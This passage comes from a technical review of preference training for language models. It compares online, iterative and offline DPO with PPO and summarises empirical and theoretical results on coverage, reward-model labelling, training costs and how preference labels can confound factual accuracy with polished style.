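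The win rate held steady with small amounts of shuffling, then dropped sharply as the amount increased. Responses can therefore be slightly stale without doing much harm. This fits the experiments by Lanchantin and colleagues, where a response-generating model updated every 100 steps still beat one that was never updated.

Higher-quality responses were not enough either. Tang and colleagues generated both responses in each pair with the final online policy and labelled them with the golden judge. Offline training on these pairs improved the SFT model only slightly, even though they came from a much better model. Because the loss depends only on the ratio between the two responses' probabilities, a model can learn to rank two excellent responses correctly and still almost never generate either.

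Preference pairs worked better when at least one response came from the SFT model. Pairing SFT responses with those from a partly trained online policy gave better results than pairing responses from the partly trained and fully trained policies. The original datasets were also hard to beat. Tang and colleagues had trained the SFT model on both responses in every pair, so it already wrote responses similar to those in the datasets.

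In the same study, poor ranking accuracy did not seem to explain why offline policies did worse than online ones. The separate preference models ranked pairs more accurately than the policies, with 70% to 90% accuracy in training. But offline policies ranked 60% to 70% of the original pairs correctly, while online policies ranked fewer than half correctly and still generated better responses. Among the offline runs alone, accuracy was barely related to the win rate.

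This is understandable because online training never trains the policy to rank the original pairs. Once the policy improves on one batch, it generates different responses for the next. The average probability of the chosen responses in the original pairs also fell in every setting, and it fell most offline. This likelihood displacement means an offline policy can get better at telling chosen responses from rejected ones without learning to write the chosen ones.

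### What coverage leaves out

Training on the shuffled pairs usually produced a worse policy than the online run, even though both covered exactly the same responses. This is consistent with the coverage theorem of Song and colleagues, which doesn't show that a small network will learn an accurate implicit reward in a few thousand training steps.

Two further results suggest that the difficulty was fitting the data. When Tang and colleagues increased the policy's size to 11 billion parameters, shuffled pairs closed much of the gap to online training on two of three datasets, while ordinary offline training caught up more slowly. When they replaced the IPO loss with SFT on the better response of each pair, shuffled pairs did about as well as online training, so coverage explained the gap much better.

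A likely reason is that a network with limited capacity cannot fit every comparison at once. In online training, it only has to rank the responses it currently writes. In shuffled training, it also has to rank clumsy early emails it would no longer write and very good ones it cannot write yet. Online DPO had the same advantage in Shi and colleagues' three-reply example. Tang and colleagues didn't test this mechanism directly.

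### One round of iterative DPO

Iterative DPO collects new responses in large batches and trains on each batch before collecting the next. Online DPO does the same with very small batches, in the extreme case at every training step. Here is one round for a single prompt, with $\beta = 0.1$:

1. The current policy writes two emails to the professor. One gives a short apology and a new date, and the other apologises for three paragraphs.
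2. A labeller picks the better email. If the labeller is a reward model that scores them 2.1 and 1.4, the short email becomes the chosen response.
3. The program looks up the log-probabilities of both emails. Suppose they are −36 and −37 under the policy, and −42 and −45 under the reference policy. The implicit rewards are then 0.6 for the short email and 0.8 for the long one, which is the wrong order. The DPO loss is 0.80, and the update shifts probability from the long email towards the short one.
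4. After training on many such pairs, the updated policy writes the responses for the next round.

A fixed dataset of polite and curt emails would never have produced this correction, because it contains no three-paragraph apologies.

Developers also have to choose the reference policy for the next round. Xu and colleagues replaced it each time with the latest trained model, but Kim and colleagues warn against this. If every round fully optimises the same reward, then after $K$ rounds the policy is proportional to

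$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\exp\big(K r(y)/\beta\big),$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the original reference policy. Four rounds at $\beta = 0.1$ thus have the same effect as one round at $\beta = 0.025$, and with enough rounds the policy always writes the highest-scoring response. Keeping the original reference policy avoids this compounding.

Kim and colleagues saw a mild version of the problem with REBEL, a method that trains log-ratios to match differences in reward and resets the reference policy each round. Its length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 peaked at 43.8% in the third round and fell to 42.9% by the fifth. Their modified version, which subtracts from the reward what the policy has already learned, was still improving in the fifth round, when it reached 44.1%.

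### Who labels the new responses

People could label every new batch, but training would have to pause while they did. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) notes that frequently querying a human or model judge can add substantially to the cost. Guo et al. used another language model as the judge. Xu et al., Lanchantin et al. and Swamy et al. used an explicit reward model, the component that DPO was meant to remove.

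An explicit reward model is convenient here because it scores responses one at a time. Choosing the best and worst of 25 summaries takes 25 scores, while a judge that compared every pair would need 300 comparisons. A developer can also train the reward model once on human labels and reuse it in every round. With this model, iterative DPO has both the explicit reward and the online responses of the two-stage pipeline, and differs from it mainly in replacing PPO with the DPO loss.

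The reward model's errors become errors in the policy's training labels. If the reward model overrates long emails, it picks the longer ones in the first round. The policy then writes longer emails, and the reward model picks the longest of those in the next round. More rounds add more labels with the same error. Kim and colleagues note that the policy's preferences converge to those of the labeller, whether or not those match people's preferences. Their guarantee for training directly on a reward model's scores includes an error term for the reward model that neither more samples nor more rounds can reduce.

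Labelling errors can also grow during training. Tang and colleagues found that their smaller preference models agreed less and less with the golden judge as the online policy moved away from the data those models had learned from. Training on new responses brings the preference pairs closer to what the policy currently produces, but those responses are less like the data the preference model was trained on.

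Converting scores to labels also loses information. If the reward model always picks the higher-scoring response, a score difference of 0.1 produces the same label as a difference of 3. The labels for each pair are also unanimous, so nothing limits the reward gap between its two responses. One alternative is to draw the label at random with the Bradley-Terry probability, which is 67% for the two emails above. Another, preference distillation, trains on the probability itself. Kim and colleagues extended preference distillation to repeated rounds, and the model's AlpacaEval win rate rose from 37.9% to 44.0% over three of them.

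### How one round can help the next

Kim and colleagues, who proved the offline lower bound described earlier, also show how repeated rounds can avoid much of the disadvantage of a poor starting policy. In the mechanism they call coverage improvement, a better policy generates responses that cover the optimal policy better, so the next batch of labels is more informative.

Let $r_k$ be an upper limit on the distance between the policy's parameters and the optimal ones after round $k$. Let $C(r)$ be the worst coverage of the optimal policy by any policy within distance $r$ of it. Coverage here compares how much the responses' features vary under the two policies, instead of comparing the responses' probabilities. With $n$ new comparisons, and ignoring a logarithmic factor, the next limit is given by

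$$r_{k+1}^2 = \frac{A\, C(r_k)}{n},$$

where $A$ collects the constants. It holds with high probability if $n$ is large enough.

Kim and colleagues prove that $C(r)$ is at most $e^{2r}$. Suppose it equals $e^{2r}$, $A/n$ is 0.01 and the starting distance is 2. The limit then falls to 0.74, 0.21, 0.12 and 0.11 over four rounds. If all four batches had come from the starting policy, the same formula would give a limit of 0.37 instead of 0.11. With a tenth as many comparisons per round, the limit after the first round would be 2.3, which is above the starting distance, so the formula would not guarantee any improvement.

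The main theorem applies this step repeatedly. When $\beta$ is about $1/R$, where $R$ limits the size of the parameters, it bounds the KL divergence from the optimal policy after $K$ rounds by the larger of two terms, up to constants and logarithmic factors:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_K \,\|\, \pi^*) \lesssim \max\left(\frac{R^2}{n},\; R^2 \eta^{2K}\right).$$

The number $\eta$, between 0 and 1, sets how fast the error shrinks per round. The first term depends on the batch size but no longer on the starting policy's coverage, although that coverage still sets the minimum batch size. The second term falls exponentially with the number of rounds.

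To get within a distance $\varepsilon$ of the optimal parameters, offline DPO may need about $C/\varepsilon^2$ comparisons, where $C$ is the starting coverage constant. Repeated rounds need about $\ln(R/\varepsilon)$ batches, each the size of the larger of $C$ and $R^2/\varepsilon^2$. In one worst case in the paper, $C$ is about $e^R$. With $R = 10$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, that means 2.2 million comparisons offline or about 110,000 over five rounds. With $R = 5$ and the same $\varepsilon$, it means about 15,000 offline or 10,000 over four rounds. New rounds therefore save far more comparisons when the starting policy covers the optimal one poorly. These figures omit large constant factors, so they shouldn't be used to plan a real dataset.

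The proof assumes that:

- labels follow the Bradley-Terry model with the true reward, so the labeller makes no systematic errors;
- the policy is a simple softmax model, in which each response's log-probability changes linearly with a list of fixed features, and it can express the optimal policy;
- the optimal policy's responses vary in every feature;
- coverage grows in a regular way with distance from the optimal policy;
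- every round finds the exact minimum of the DPO loss on its batch.

The last assumption means the theorem can't explain the results with shuffled pairs. The shuffled data included late batches, which should cover a good policy well, and the order of the pairs wouldn't affect a learner that always finds the exact minimum. Coverage improvement explains why a round of new labels can help more than a round of old ones, but the effect of order needs a separate explanation based on how real networks train.

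Kim and colleagues tested the prediction on summaries of Reddit posts, using a 1.4-billion-parameter policy and a reward model as labeller. On-policy DPO improved steadily over five rounds, while five passes over the first round's pairs brought early gains, then a plateau and some decline. They also trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on UltraFeedback prompts. Its length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 rose from 32.0% to 39.8%, 43.2% and 45.4% over three on-policy rounds, compared with 41.3% after three offline passes. Offline DPO scored higher on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, with 57.2% against 55.5%.

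These results are consistent with the theory but don't isolate the effect of coverage. In the summary experiment, the online runs received five batches of labelled pairs while the offline runs reused one, so some of the online advantage could come from having more labelled pairs. A better test would give the offline runs five separate batches generated by the starting policy.

### Mixing old and new pairs

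New responses need not replace existing data. Li and Khashabi (2025), in *SIMPLEMIX*, drew half of the responses from existing preference datasets and half from the SFT model, then ran ordinary DPO. An explicit reward model labelled the UltraFeedback pairs. The SFT model wrote its responses before training began, so this approach reduces the mismatch in authorship but lets the new responses go stale. The table shows length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0 after training on equal numbers of UltraFeedback pairs:

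| Responses used for DPO | Tulu-3-8B-SFT | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| No DPO | 8.5% | 24.4% |
| Existing only | 14.2% | 27.9% |
| SFT model's own only | 15.2% | 27.3% |
| Half of each | 20.6% | 29.4% |

Neither source was clearly better overall, because each helped with different requests. For Llama, training on its own responses gave win rates 5.7 points higher on mathematics and 7.0 higher on coding, but 2.9 lower on creative writing and 3.3 lower on personal recommendations. Existing pairs come from many models, so they may show a wider range of good answers to open-ended requests.

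Variety alone didn't produce the gain. When Li and Khashabi sampled more randomly from Llama or prompted it for more varied answers, quality dropped and the trained models were worse. Performance improved when they kept only the best 40% of the existing pairs, ranked by the total reward of the two responses, and mixed them with an equal amount of new data. They caution that they couldn't search all possible training settings and that models used as judges have biases.

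*AIR* (2025) tested how to combine the two sources within a pair, using four responses from the Tulu SFT model and four from other models for each instruction. Pairing each of the other models' responses with one of Tulu's beat using only other models' responses by 1.38 points and using only Tulu's by 2.56. The distribution of quality differences was the same in every condition, so larger differences within the mixed pairs can't explain their advantage. The result agrees with Tang and colleagues' finding that one response from the SFT model was enough to make a pair useful.

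The best order depends on the model. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice for Direct Preference Optimization-based LM Alignment?*, trained three models for two rounds in every combination of existing and new pairs, with one preference model labelling all of them. These are again length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0:

| Pairs | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Zephyr-7B after SFT | Phi-2 |
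|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 24.6% | 8.1% | 5.8% |
| Existing, then existing | 27.8% | 23.8% | 6.4% |
| Existing, then new | 40.6% | 33.3% | 4.9% |
| New, then existing | 36.4% | about 22% | 5.7% |
| New, then new | 44.5% | about 19% | 5.6% |

Llama did best with new pairs in both rounds. Zephyr did best when existing pairs came first, and much worse with two rounds of its own responses. Phi-2 hardly changed under any order.

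Sun and colleagues propose that a model first needs varied responses to learn what the labeller prefers, and only later benefits from high-quality responses of its own. Zhao and colleagues' survey gives a compatible reason. Outside responses can show a model behaviour it doesn't yet produce reliably, while its own responses let training correct what it actually does. For example, a weak model trained on two bad emails it wrote learns only which is less bad. Sun and colleagues formed their idea after seeing these results, but they also report support for it from experiments with Qwen and Pythia models.

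Kim and colleagues provide a theoretical case for mixing. In their method, half of each batch comes from the current policy and half from a fixed distribution, chosen to make the comparisons as informative as possible about every feature of the responses. The method then needs only two rounds, and the number of comparisons it needs no longer depends on how well the starting policy covers the optimal one. The fixed half differs from an ordinary preference dataset because a developer has to construct it by solving an optimisation problem over the possible responses to every prompt, and a real language model has far too many responses for that.

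## Direct comparisons of DPO and PPO

Since 2023, researchers have directly compared whole DPO and PPO training runs, each with its own data, settings and software. Their results disagree. The first trials favoured DPO, the next ones favoured PPO, and a 2026 trial on small models found hardly any difference. One reason for the disagreement is that PPO's performance depends heavily on how well a team implements it.

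### The first trials

Rafailov and colleagues first compared DPO and PPO on a task for which they knew the true reward. GPT-2-large had to write a positive continuation of the opening of a film review. A sentiment classifier labelled the preference pairs and scored the results. Across runs with different settings, DPO achieved a higher reward than PPO at every KL divergence from the reference policy.

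DPO also outperformed PPO when PPO used the classifier's own scores instead of a learned reward model. No method can achieve a higher reward at a given KL divergence than the optimal policy for the true reward, so this version of PPO must have fallen well short of its optimum. The experiment is good evidence that PPO was hard to run well in 2023, even with tuning and normalised rewards, but it isn't evidence that DPO learns more from the labels.

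In the second task, both methods trained GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, to summarise Reddit posts. GPT-4 compared each summary with one that a person had written. When both models always chose the most likely next token, DPO won 61% of its comparisons and PPO won 57%. When the models sampled more randomly, PPO's win rate could fall to that of the original GPT-J, while DPO's fell less.

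In a direct comparison, people preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's 58% of the time. GPT-4's preference depended on the prompt. It chose DPO's summaries 47% of the time when asked only which summary covered the important points better, but 54% of the time when also asked which was more concise. Rafailov and colleagues used the second prompt for their main results because it matched people's choices more closely.

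Rafailov et al. also tested the DPO and PPO summarisers on news articles, which neither had seen in training. DPO won 36% of comparisons with the original summaries and PPO won 26%, although PPO had trained on additional unlabelled Reddit posts.

The dialogue experiment, which used Pythia-2.8B and Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, offers only an indirect comparison of DPO and PPO. The only PPO model was one that other developers had released, and the researchers found no prompt or sampling temperature that made it better than the base Pythia model. They instead used best-of-128 sampling as a rough substitute for PPO. DPO did about as well as this substitute or better, with a small fraction of the computation per answer.

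### Dialogue with a better PPO

In 2024, Xu and colleagues compared DPO and PPO on the same dialogue data, using Llama-2-7B and their own PPO set-up. GPT-4 judged the two models' answers to 100 test queries twice, with the order swapped, and a changed verdict counted as a tie. PPO won 42 comparisons and DPO won 30, with 28 ties. Human raters gave a similar result, preferring PPO in 45% of comparisons and DPO in 29%, with 26% ties, although they agreed with GPT-4 on only 60% of comparisons.

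The GPT-4 result is weak evidence on its own. If the two models were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 42 to 30 would occur about one time in five. A separate reward model, which the researchers used only for evaluation, provides better support. It gave the SFT model an average score of 0.532, DPO 0.611 and PPO 0.718. Iterative DPO, which used a learned reward model to label its new responses, scored 0.678. Against PPO, it won 28 comparisons, lost 36 and tied 36.

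DPO's score stayed between 0.597 and 0.611 for the three values of $\beta$ tested, so poor tuning of $\beta$ doesn't explain why it scored lower than PPO. PPO was more sensitive, falling from 0.718 to 0.629 when $\beta$ rose from 0.1 to 0.2. Xu and colleagues also tried several batch sizes for DPO and reported the best result. For PPO, they kept the checkpoint that did best on validation data.

The choice of data had a larger effect than the choice of algorithm. When the researchers trained on only the part of the dataset about helpfulness, PPO's score fell to 0.602, slightly below DPO's score when trained on the full dataset. DPO's score fell to 0.544, barely above the SFT model's.

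### Code, with tests as the reward

Xu and colleagues also trained models to write programs. On APPS, a collection of programming problems, PPO received a reward of 10 if a program passed every test and 0 otherwise. Because these experiments used no learned reward model, they can't show whether such a model learns more from preference labels than DPO does.

APPS has no preference pairs, so PPO's rival was iterative DPO. The model wrote five programs for each problem, and the tests sorted them into correct and incorrect ones. If all five failed, the researchers used a correct solution from the dataset as the chosen response. The table shows the share of problems that Code Llama 34B solved in five attempts, including results for PPO as Xu and colleagues improved its implementation step by step:

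| Training | Introductory | Interview | Competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 38.6% | 10.1% | 3.9% |
| Iterative DPO | 34.2% | 9.3% | 3.7% |
| Basic PPO | 18.0% | 2.4% | 1.1% |
| With normalised advantages | 38.1% | 11.4% | 4.6% |
| With larger batches as well | 42.3% | 14.6% | 7.5% |
| With a moving reference policy as well | 44.4% | 18.0% | 9.1% |

After basic PPO training, the model solved fewer than half as many introductory problems as before. A team that tested only this version of PPO would have concluded that DPO was far better. Normalising the advantages, which rescales them to a standard size within each batch, recovered most of the lost performance. Larger batches make each update less noisy, which helps when few programs pass their tests.

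The last change lets the reference policy slowly track the policy being trained. Xu and colleagues reason that a fixed reference would keep the policy too close to the SFT model on hard tasks. But a moving reference loosens the KL penalty, so the best PPO run no longer optimises quite the objective from which DPO was derived.

In dialogue, basic PPO scored 0.706, and all three changes together added only 0.012. PPO's advantage on code also depended on model size. The 7-billion-parameter PPO model solved 29.4% of introductory problems, slightly fewer than the SFT model's 30.0%.

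CodeContests, a harder set of competition problems, gave the most extreme result. Each model generated 1,000 programs per problem and submitted the 10 that did best on the public tests. The SFT model solved 15.2% of the problems, PPO solved 22.4%, and iterative DPO solved 3.2%. Ordinary DPO, trained on correct and incorrect programs from the dataset, solved none and often generated meaningless fragments of code.

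A score of zero means that DPO destroyed an ability the model already had, rather than just learning too little from the labels. Either likelihood displacement or unsuitable training settings could cause this. DPO also did much worse when it started from a model that had not yet learned the task. With the 13-billion-parameter Code Llama on APPS, DPO averaged 0.24% from the pre-trained model and 12.8% from the SFT model, while PPO averaged 13.8% and 15.1%.

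### One ingredient at a time

In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied how much the preference data, the algorithm, the reward model and the prompts used for PPO sampling each contribute to performance. They started from TÜLU 2 13B, an open chat model from the Allen Institute for AI, and varied each part.

Better preference data helped most, raising scores on instruction-following and truthfulness tests by up to 8 points. Replacing DPO with PPO came second, with gains of up to 2.5 points in mathematics and 1.2 in general domains. Scaling up the reward model raised mathematics scores by up to 5 points but barely changed the other results. Additional unlabelled prompts helped least, and mainly when they resembled the test, for example when the goal was to improve at mathematics.

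The comparison of algorithms is unusually well controlled because DPO and the reward model learned from the same preference pairs. PPO scored 0.7 points higher than DPO on average across five datasets. It was 2.9 points better in coding and 2.3 points better in safety, but 2.5 points worse in truthfulness. The PPO models were also more likely to work through mathematics problems step by step, which may explain part of their gain in reasoning. A developer who cares mostly about truthfulness could reasonably conclude that these results favour DPO.

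Lambert, a co-author, argues in Interconnects' *RLHF roundup* that algorithm variants usually differ less than popular datasets do. He also reports that some people in the field consider the open-source tools for large-scale RLHF largely broken. If they are right, public trials may underestimate what PPO can do inside a well-equipped company.

### Recent results and the order of stages

PPO's lead does not appear consistently in newer work. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026) compared several algorithms on three families of small models, using eight kinds of question, from mathematics to role-play. SmolLM-3B averaged 4.84 before training, 4.94 after PPO, 4.70 after DPO and 4.69 after GRPO. Llama-3.2-3B averaged 6.33 before training, 6.45 after DPO, 6.36 after GRPO and 6.23 after PPO. In the third family, all three algorithms scored between 7.35 and 7.39.

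All three algorithms left the first two models close to their starting scores, so there was little improvement by which to compare them. The largest difference came from an apparently failed ORPO run on Llama. ORPO, a preference method with no reference policy, scored only 2.12 there, compared with 4.70 on SmolLM.

Developers increasingly use DPO and online reinforcement learning at different stages of training. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) describes how earlier systems used PPO or DPO to improve instruction-following, safety and general quality. Newer reasoning models rely more on reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks a mathematical answer or runs tests on code. Zhao and colleagues also describe recent systems as combining supervised training, preference optimisation and online reinforcement learning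 in a sequence of stages.

This division makes sense because the two kinds of feedback suit different tasks. People can compare two drafts of an email to a professor for tact, which no program can check, and DPO can learn from a fixed set of such comparisons. A program can reliably score every new attempt at a checkable mathematics problem with very little computation, so the weaknesses of a learned reward model matter much less there.

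GRPO is a common choice for tasks whose answers can be checked, and *Towards Efficient and Effective Alignment of Large Language Models* (2025) notes its use in the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. It compares each attempt's reward with the average for its group, so training depends on some attempts doing better than others. If one of four attempts at a problem is correct and earns 1 while the others earn 0, the average is 0.25, so the correct attempt is 0.75 above it and the others are 0.25 below. If all four fail, they all equal the average, and the reward gives no reason to favour any of them. Earlier training stages therefore need to get the model to succeed sometimes.

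*StatLLaMA* (2026) reports switching from GRPO to DPO while training a language model for statistics. The developers tried three GRPO configurations with different adapter sizes and mixtures of statistics and mathematics problems. GRPO was very sensitive to these choices and often improved one ability while worsening another. DPO was more stable, and they used the resulting model as the main candidate for a final round of fine-tuning. Three configurations are too few to show that GRPO couldn't have worked, but a small team may not have the resources to try many more.

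### Offline training for research agents

*OffSeeker* trained Qwen3-8B as a research agent with only SFT and DPO and got good results, even though such agents seem poorly suited to offline training. They search the web over many steps, and each search changes what they see next. DPO improved the SFT model on all six benchmarks, by 1.0 to 3.9 points.

*OffSeeker* also reports scores for other agents, some of them before and after online reinforcement learning. GAIA tests general assistance with tools, and the Chinese and English versions of BrowseComp test whether an agent can find facts that are hard to locate online.

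| Agent | Training after SFT | GAIA | BrowseComp, Chinese | BrowseComp, English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OffSeeker, 8 billion | DPO | 47.6 → 51.5 | 24.2 → 26.6 | 10.6 → 12.8 |
| DeepDive, 9 billion | Online | not reported | 15.7 → 15.1 | 5.6 → 6.3 |
| WebSailor-V2, 30 billion | Online | 66.0 → 74.1 | 28.3 → 44.1 | 24.4 → 35.3 |

The benefit of online training ranges from almost nothing for DeepDive to nearly 16 points for WebSailor-V2, and DPO's gains fall near the lower end of that range. The agents differ in size, training data and base model, so the table can't show what online training would have added to OffSeeker. WebExplorer, an 8-billion-parameter agent trained online, beat OffSeeker on three of the six benchmarks, scoring 31.8 to OffSeeker's 26.6 on the Chinese version of BrowseComp. OffSeeker's strong scores come largely from SFT on 33,000 successful research attempts, since the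 model was already competitive before DPO.

### What each method costs

In 16-bit precision, the weights of a 13-billion-parameter network take up about 26 gigabytes. PPO's four networks need about 104 gigabytes if they are all this size, and DPO's two need about 52. Training requires considerably more memory for each network it updates. PPO updates the policy and the value network, while DPO updates only the policy. DPO also doesn't need the reference policy during training if that network's log-probabilities are stored in advance.

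The larger difference is often in training time. In the experiments by Ivison and colleagues, DPO took about 9 hours, while PPO took about three days, plus around 10 hours to train the reward model. Generating responses took up more than 95% of PPO's time, so everything else took less than four hours. Faster text generation would therefore remove most of the difference. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* describes running the reward model and the reference policy in parallel, but this speeds up only the scoring.

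GRPO uses less memory than PPO but still generates many responses. In *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* (2026), which trained models on people's values in different countries, GRPO sampled 16 responses per prompt and made two passes over the data. On 10,000 prompts, this setup would generate and score 320,000 responses, while offline DPO would generate none.

Training agents adds the cost of using outside services. *OffSeeker* reports that 50 training steps with GRPO cost about $350 in search fees, and that each step took 20 to 30 minutes. The paper lists the cost of its offline training as zero, but this excludes the searches needed to create the data. At the paper's price of $1 per thousand searches, 33,000 SFT examples with about 11 tool calls each would cost up to $370. Other developers can reuse those examples for free, whereas every new online run incurs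 new search fees.

Offline DPO and the standard pipeline need the same human comparisons, so the labels cost the same, but PPO has more settings to tune. DPO's main settings are $\beta$, the learning rate, the batch size and the number of passes over the data. For PPO, Xu and colleagues also had to choose the sampling temperature, a limit on reward scores, separate learning rates for the policy and value network, and the number of smaller batches in each update. Trials therefore tend to favour DPO if they allow every method the same few tuning attempts, and PPO if they spend months tuning it.

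### Where the differences come from

Implementation has the clearest effect on these comparisons. Normalising the advantages and enlarging the batches raised PPO's score on introductory APPS problems from 18.0% to 42.3%, with the same model, problems and tests. This 24.3-point gain is more than twice the final gap between PPO and iterative DPO. The sentiment experiment supports this conclusion, because PPO lost to DPO even with the true reward.

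The effect of the reward model is harder to isolate. Ivison and colleagues kept PPO fixed and changed its reward model, which shows how much a better explicit reward model helps. They did not test PPO without an explicit reward, which would make little sense because PPO needs a score for each response.

When Xu and colleagues switched from DPO to iterative DPO in their dialogue experiment, they changed both the sampling and the reward model. The switch closed about 63% of the gap to PPO on the evaluation score, but the improvement could have come from the new responses, the reward model that labelled them, or both. Tang and colleagues used the same loss online and offline, so their experiments are better evidence that new responses matter.

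The remaining 37% is the closest these trials come to measuring the effect of the loss, since iterative DPO and PPO both used new responses and a learned reward model. But PPO generated responses throughout training and used the size of each score, while iterative DPO worked in rounds and used only which response scored higher. The methods also differed in more than the loss on APPS, where PPO may have won partly because it tried more programs. It made up to 16 passes over the problems with new attempts each time, while iterative DPO learned from five attempts at each problem and some solutions from the dataset.

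## Why preference labels alone may not separate factuality from style

Neither DPO nor PPO can learn a distinction that is missing from the preference data. A label records which answer a person preferred but not why, and the preferred answer is often both more accurate and better written. The same labels can therefore teach a model to be accurate, to sound good, or to do some of both.

### Two features and one label

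Suppose a student asks when the Berlin Wall fell. The answer can be accurate (1989) or false (1991). It can also be polished, meaning a confident and well-organised paragraph, or plain. Let the reward be

$$r = a \cdot \text{accuracy} + s \cdot \text{polish},$$

where each feature is 1 if the answer has it and 0 if not. In every training pair, the chosen answer is accurate and polished, and the rejected answer is neither. If people pick the chosen answer 90% of the time, the reward gap is 2.2. That gap equals $a + s$, so the data fix the sum of the weights but not how it divides between them:

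| Weight on accuracy | Weight on polish | Predicted preference for the chosen answer | Predicted preference for a plain true answer over a polished false one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.2 | 0 | 90% | 90% |
| 1.1 | 1.1 | 90% | 50% |
| 0 | 2.2 | 90% | 10% |

All three rows have the same loss, because no pair in the dataset sets accuracy against polish.

An explicit reward model trained on these pairs has the same problem, since its loss also depends only on the gap. PPO then optimises the policy against whichever split the reward model learned. Suppose the policy can write only the plain true answer or the polished false one, the reference policy writes each half the time, and $\beta = 0.1$. The optimal policy then writes the false answer almost never under the split in the first row, half the time under the second, and almost always under the third.

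The error can go unnoticed as long as the policy can easily write an answer that is both accurate and polished, since all three splits give that answer the top score. The error matters more when the policy doesn't know the answer, because it can usually still write a polished response but not an accurate one.

### What the base model contributes

The labels fit every row of the table equally well, so the split depends on other aspects of training, such as how strongly the network represents each feature. If both weights start at zero and the network represents the two features equally strongly, gradient descent raises them together and stops at 1.1 each. If the network instead represents polish three times as strongly, polish contributes nine times as much to the reward gap, because both the feature and its learned weight are three times as large. Polish then contributes 1.98 and factuality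 0.22, and the model gives the plain true answer only a 15% chance of being preferred to the polished false one.

Pre-training can favour accuracy. A model trained on many texts about the Berlin Wall may clearly represent the difference between a right and a wrong date, which makes accuracy easier to learn from the pairs. The reference policy may also give the true answer a higher probability. But if the plain true answer starts out nine times as likely as the polished false one, the split in the third row cancels this advantage at $\beta = 1$. At $\beta = 0.1$, the false answer becomes about 400 million times as likely as the true one.

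Pre-training helps least with facts the model never learned. Suppose the model has no information about which of two dates is right, but the more polished answer is the true one in 80% of pairs. Labellers who care only about accuracy, and pick the true answer 90% of the time, will pick the more polished answer in 74% of pairs ($0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.1$). The model fits these labels best by giving polish a weight of about 1.05, the log-odds of that choice ($\ln(0.74/0.26)$).

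In *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) tested the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters, which already had relevant knowledge. They took pairs of safe and unsafe answers, always labelled the safe one as preferred, and inserted different numbers of an emoji into the two answers. The safe answer usually had more emojis in training and fewer in the test. Even after they added 500 randomly selected pairs designed to correct the bias, the model was right in only 59.3% of test pairs, where guessing would give 50%. The model is small and the emoji cue is artificial, but the result shows that a model with prior knowledge of safety won't necessarily use it.

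### Confounding and biased labels

A model can put too much weight on polish for two reasons. One is confounding, in which accuracy and polish vary together in the data. Even if the labellers care only about the facts, the model can't learn that from such pairs, however many there are. It needs more varied pairs, such as plain true answers compared with polished false ones. If people pick the true answer in 90% of those comparisons, then $a - s = 2.2$. Together with $a + s = 2.2$, this gives a weight of 2.2 on accuracy and 0 on polish.

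The other problem is biased labels, where the labellers favour polish. Suppose they pick the polished false answer in 60% of the varied pairs because it sounds more convincing. Then $a - s$ is about −0.4, so the weight on accuracy is 0.9 and the weight on polish is 1.3. The data now determine both weights, and more labels from the same people would only make the estimate of 1.3 more precise.

How well preference labels separate factuality from style also depends on how carefully people judge. A discussion under the LessWrong forum post *Tie training can make DPO RLHF trained AIs generalize better* considers a developer who can measure only how good an answer looks after careful inspection. In that case, well-chosen pairs can reduce the weight on features that impress only a hasty judge, but they can't correct for features that also fool a careful one.

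### How a style feature gains weight

Real datasets fall between complete confounding and complete independence. Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, work out how much weight DPO then puts on "spurious" features, which predict the labels in training but don't make an answer better. They assume that the log-probability of a response depends linearly on its features, apart from a normalising term, and that the implicit reward gaps stay small. Training then settles where

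$$\Sigma\,\tilde\theta = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mu.$$

Here $\tilde\theta$ is the change in the policy's weights from the reference policy. The vector $\mu$ is the average difference between chosen and rejected responses on each feature, and the matrix $\Sigma$ is the average of the pairwise products of those differences.

The equation is easier to interpret with only two features. Score each pair +1 on accuracy if the chosen response is more accurate and −1 if the rejected one is, and do the same for polish. Let $\mu_c$ and $\mu_s$ be the average scores for accuracy and polish, and $\rho$ the average of their product. The weight on polish in the implicit reward is then

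$$\beta\tilde\theta_s = \frac{2(\mu_s - \rho\,\mu_c)}{1-\rho^2}.$$

Training can put weight on polish in two ways. The first is through a mean difference, $\mu_s$. If chosen responses are more polished on average, the first training step raises the weight on polish. The second is through correlation, $\rho$, which Moya and colleagues call leakage. If accuracy and polish go together, changing the weight on one affects how much weight is needed on the other, so polish can get a nonzero weight even when chosen responses are no more polished on average.

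The table shows the results when the chosen response is more accurate in 70% of pairs, and accuracy and polish favour the same response in 75%:

| Pairs in which the chosen response is more polished | Weight on accuracy | Weight on polish |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.07 | −0.53 |
| 60% | 0.80 | 0 |
| 70% | 0.53 | 0.53 |

In the first row, the correlation between truth and polish is enough to give polish a negative weight. True answers tend to be polished in this dataset, so labellers who cared only about accuracy would pick the polished answer more than half the time. Since they don't, the best fit penalises polish.

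Such labellers would produce the middle row, where the two routes cancel exactly. Moya and colleagues prove that a mean difference or a correlation "generically" produces a nonzero weight on spurious features. This case is an exception, but it requires choices that follow the Bradley-Terry model with accuracy as the only feature, and a network that can tell which response is accurate. Correlation between style and accuracy is therefore not enough to corrupt training, although these conditions are unlikely to hold exactly in practice. When accuracy and polish always agree, as in the original Berlin Wall dataset, $\rho$ is 1, the fraction in the formula becomes 0/0, and many splits fit equally well.

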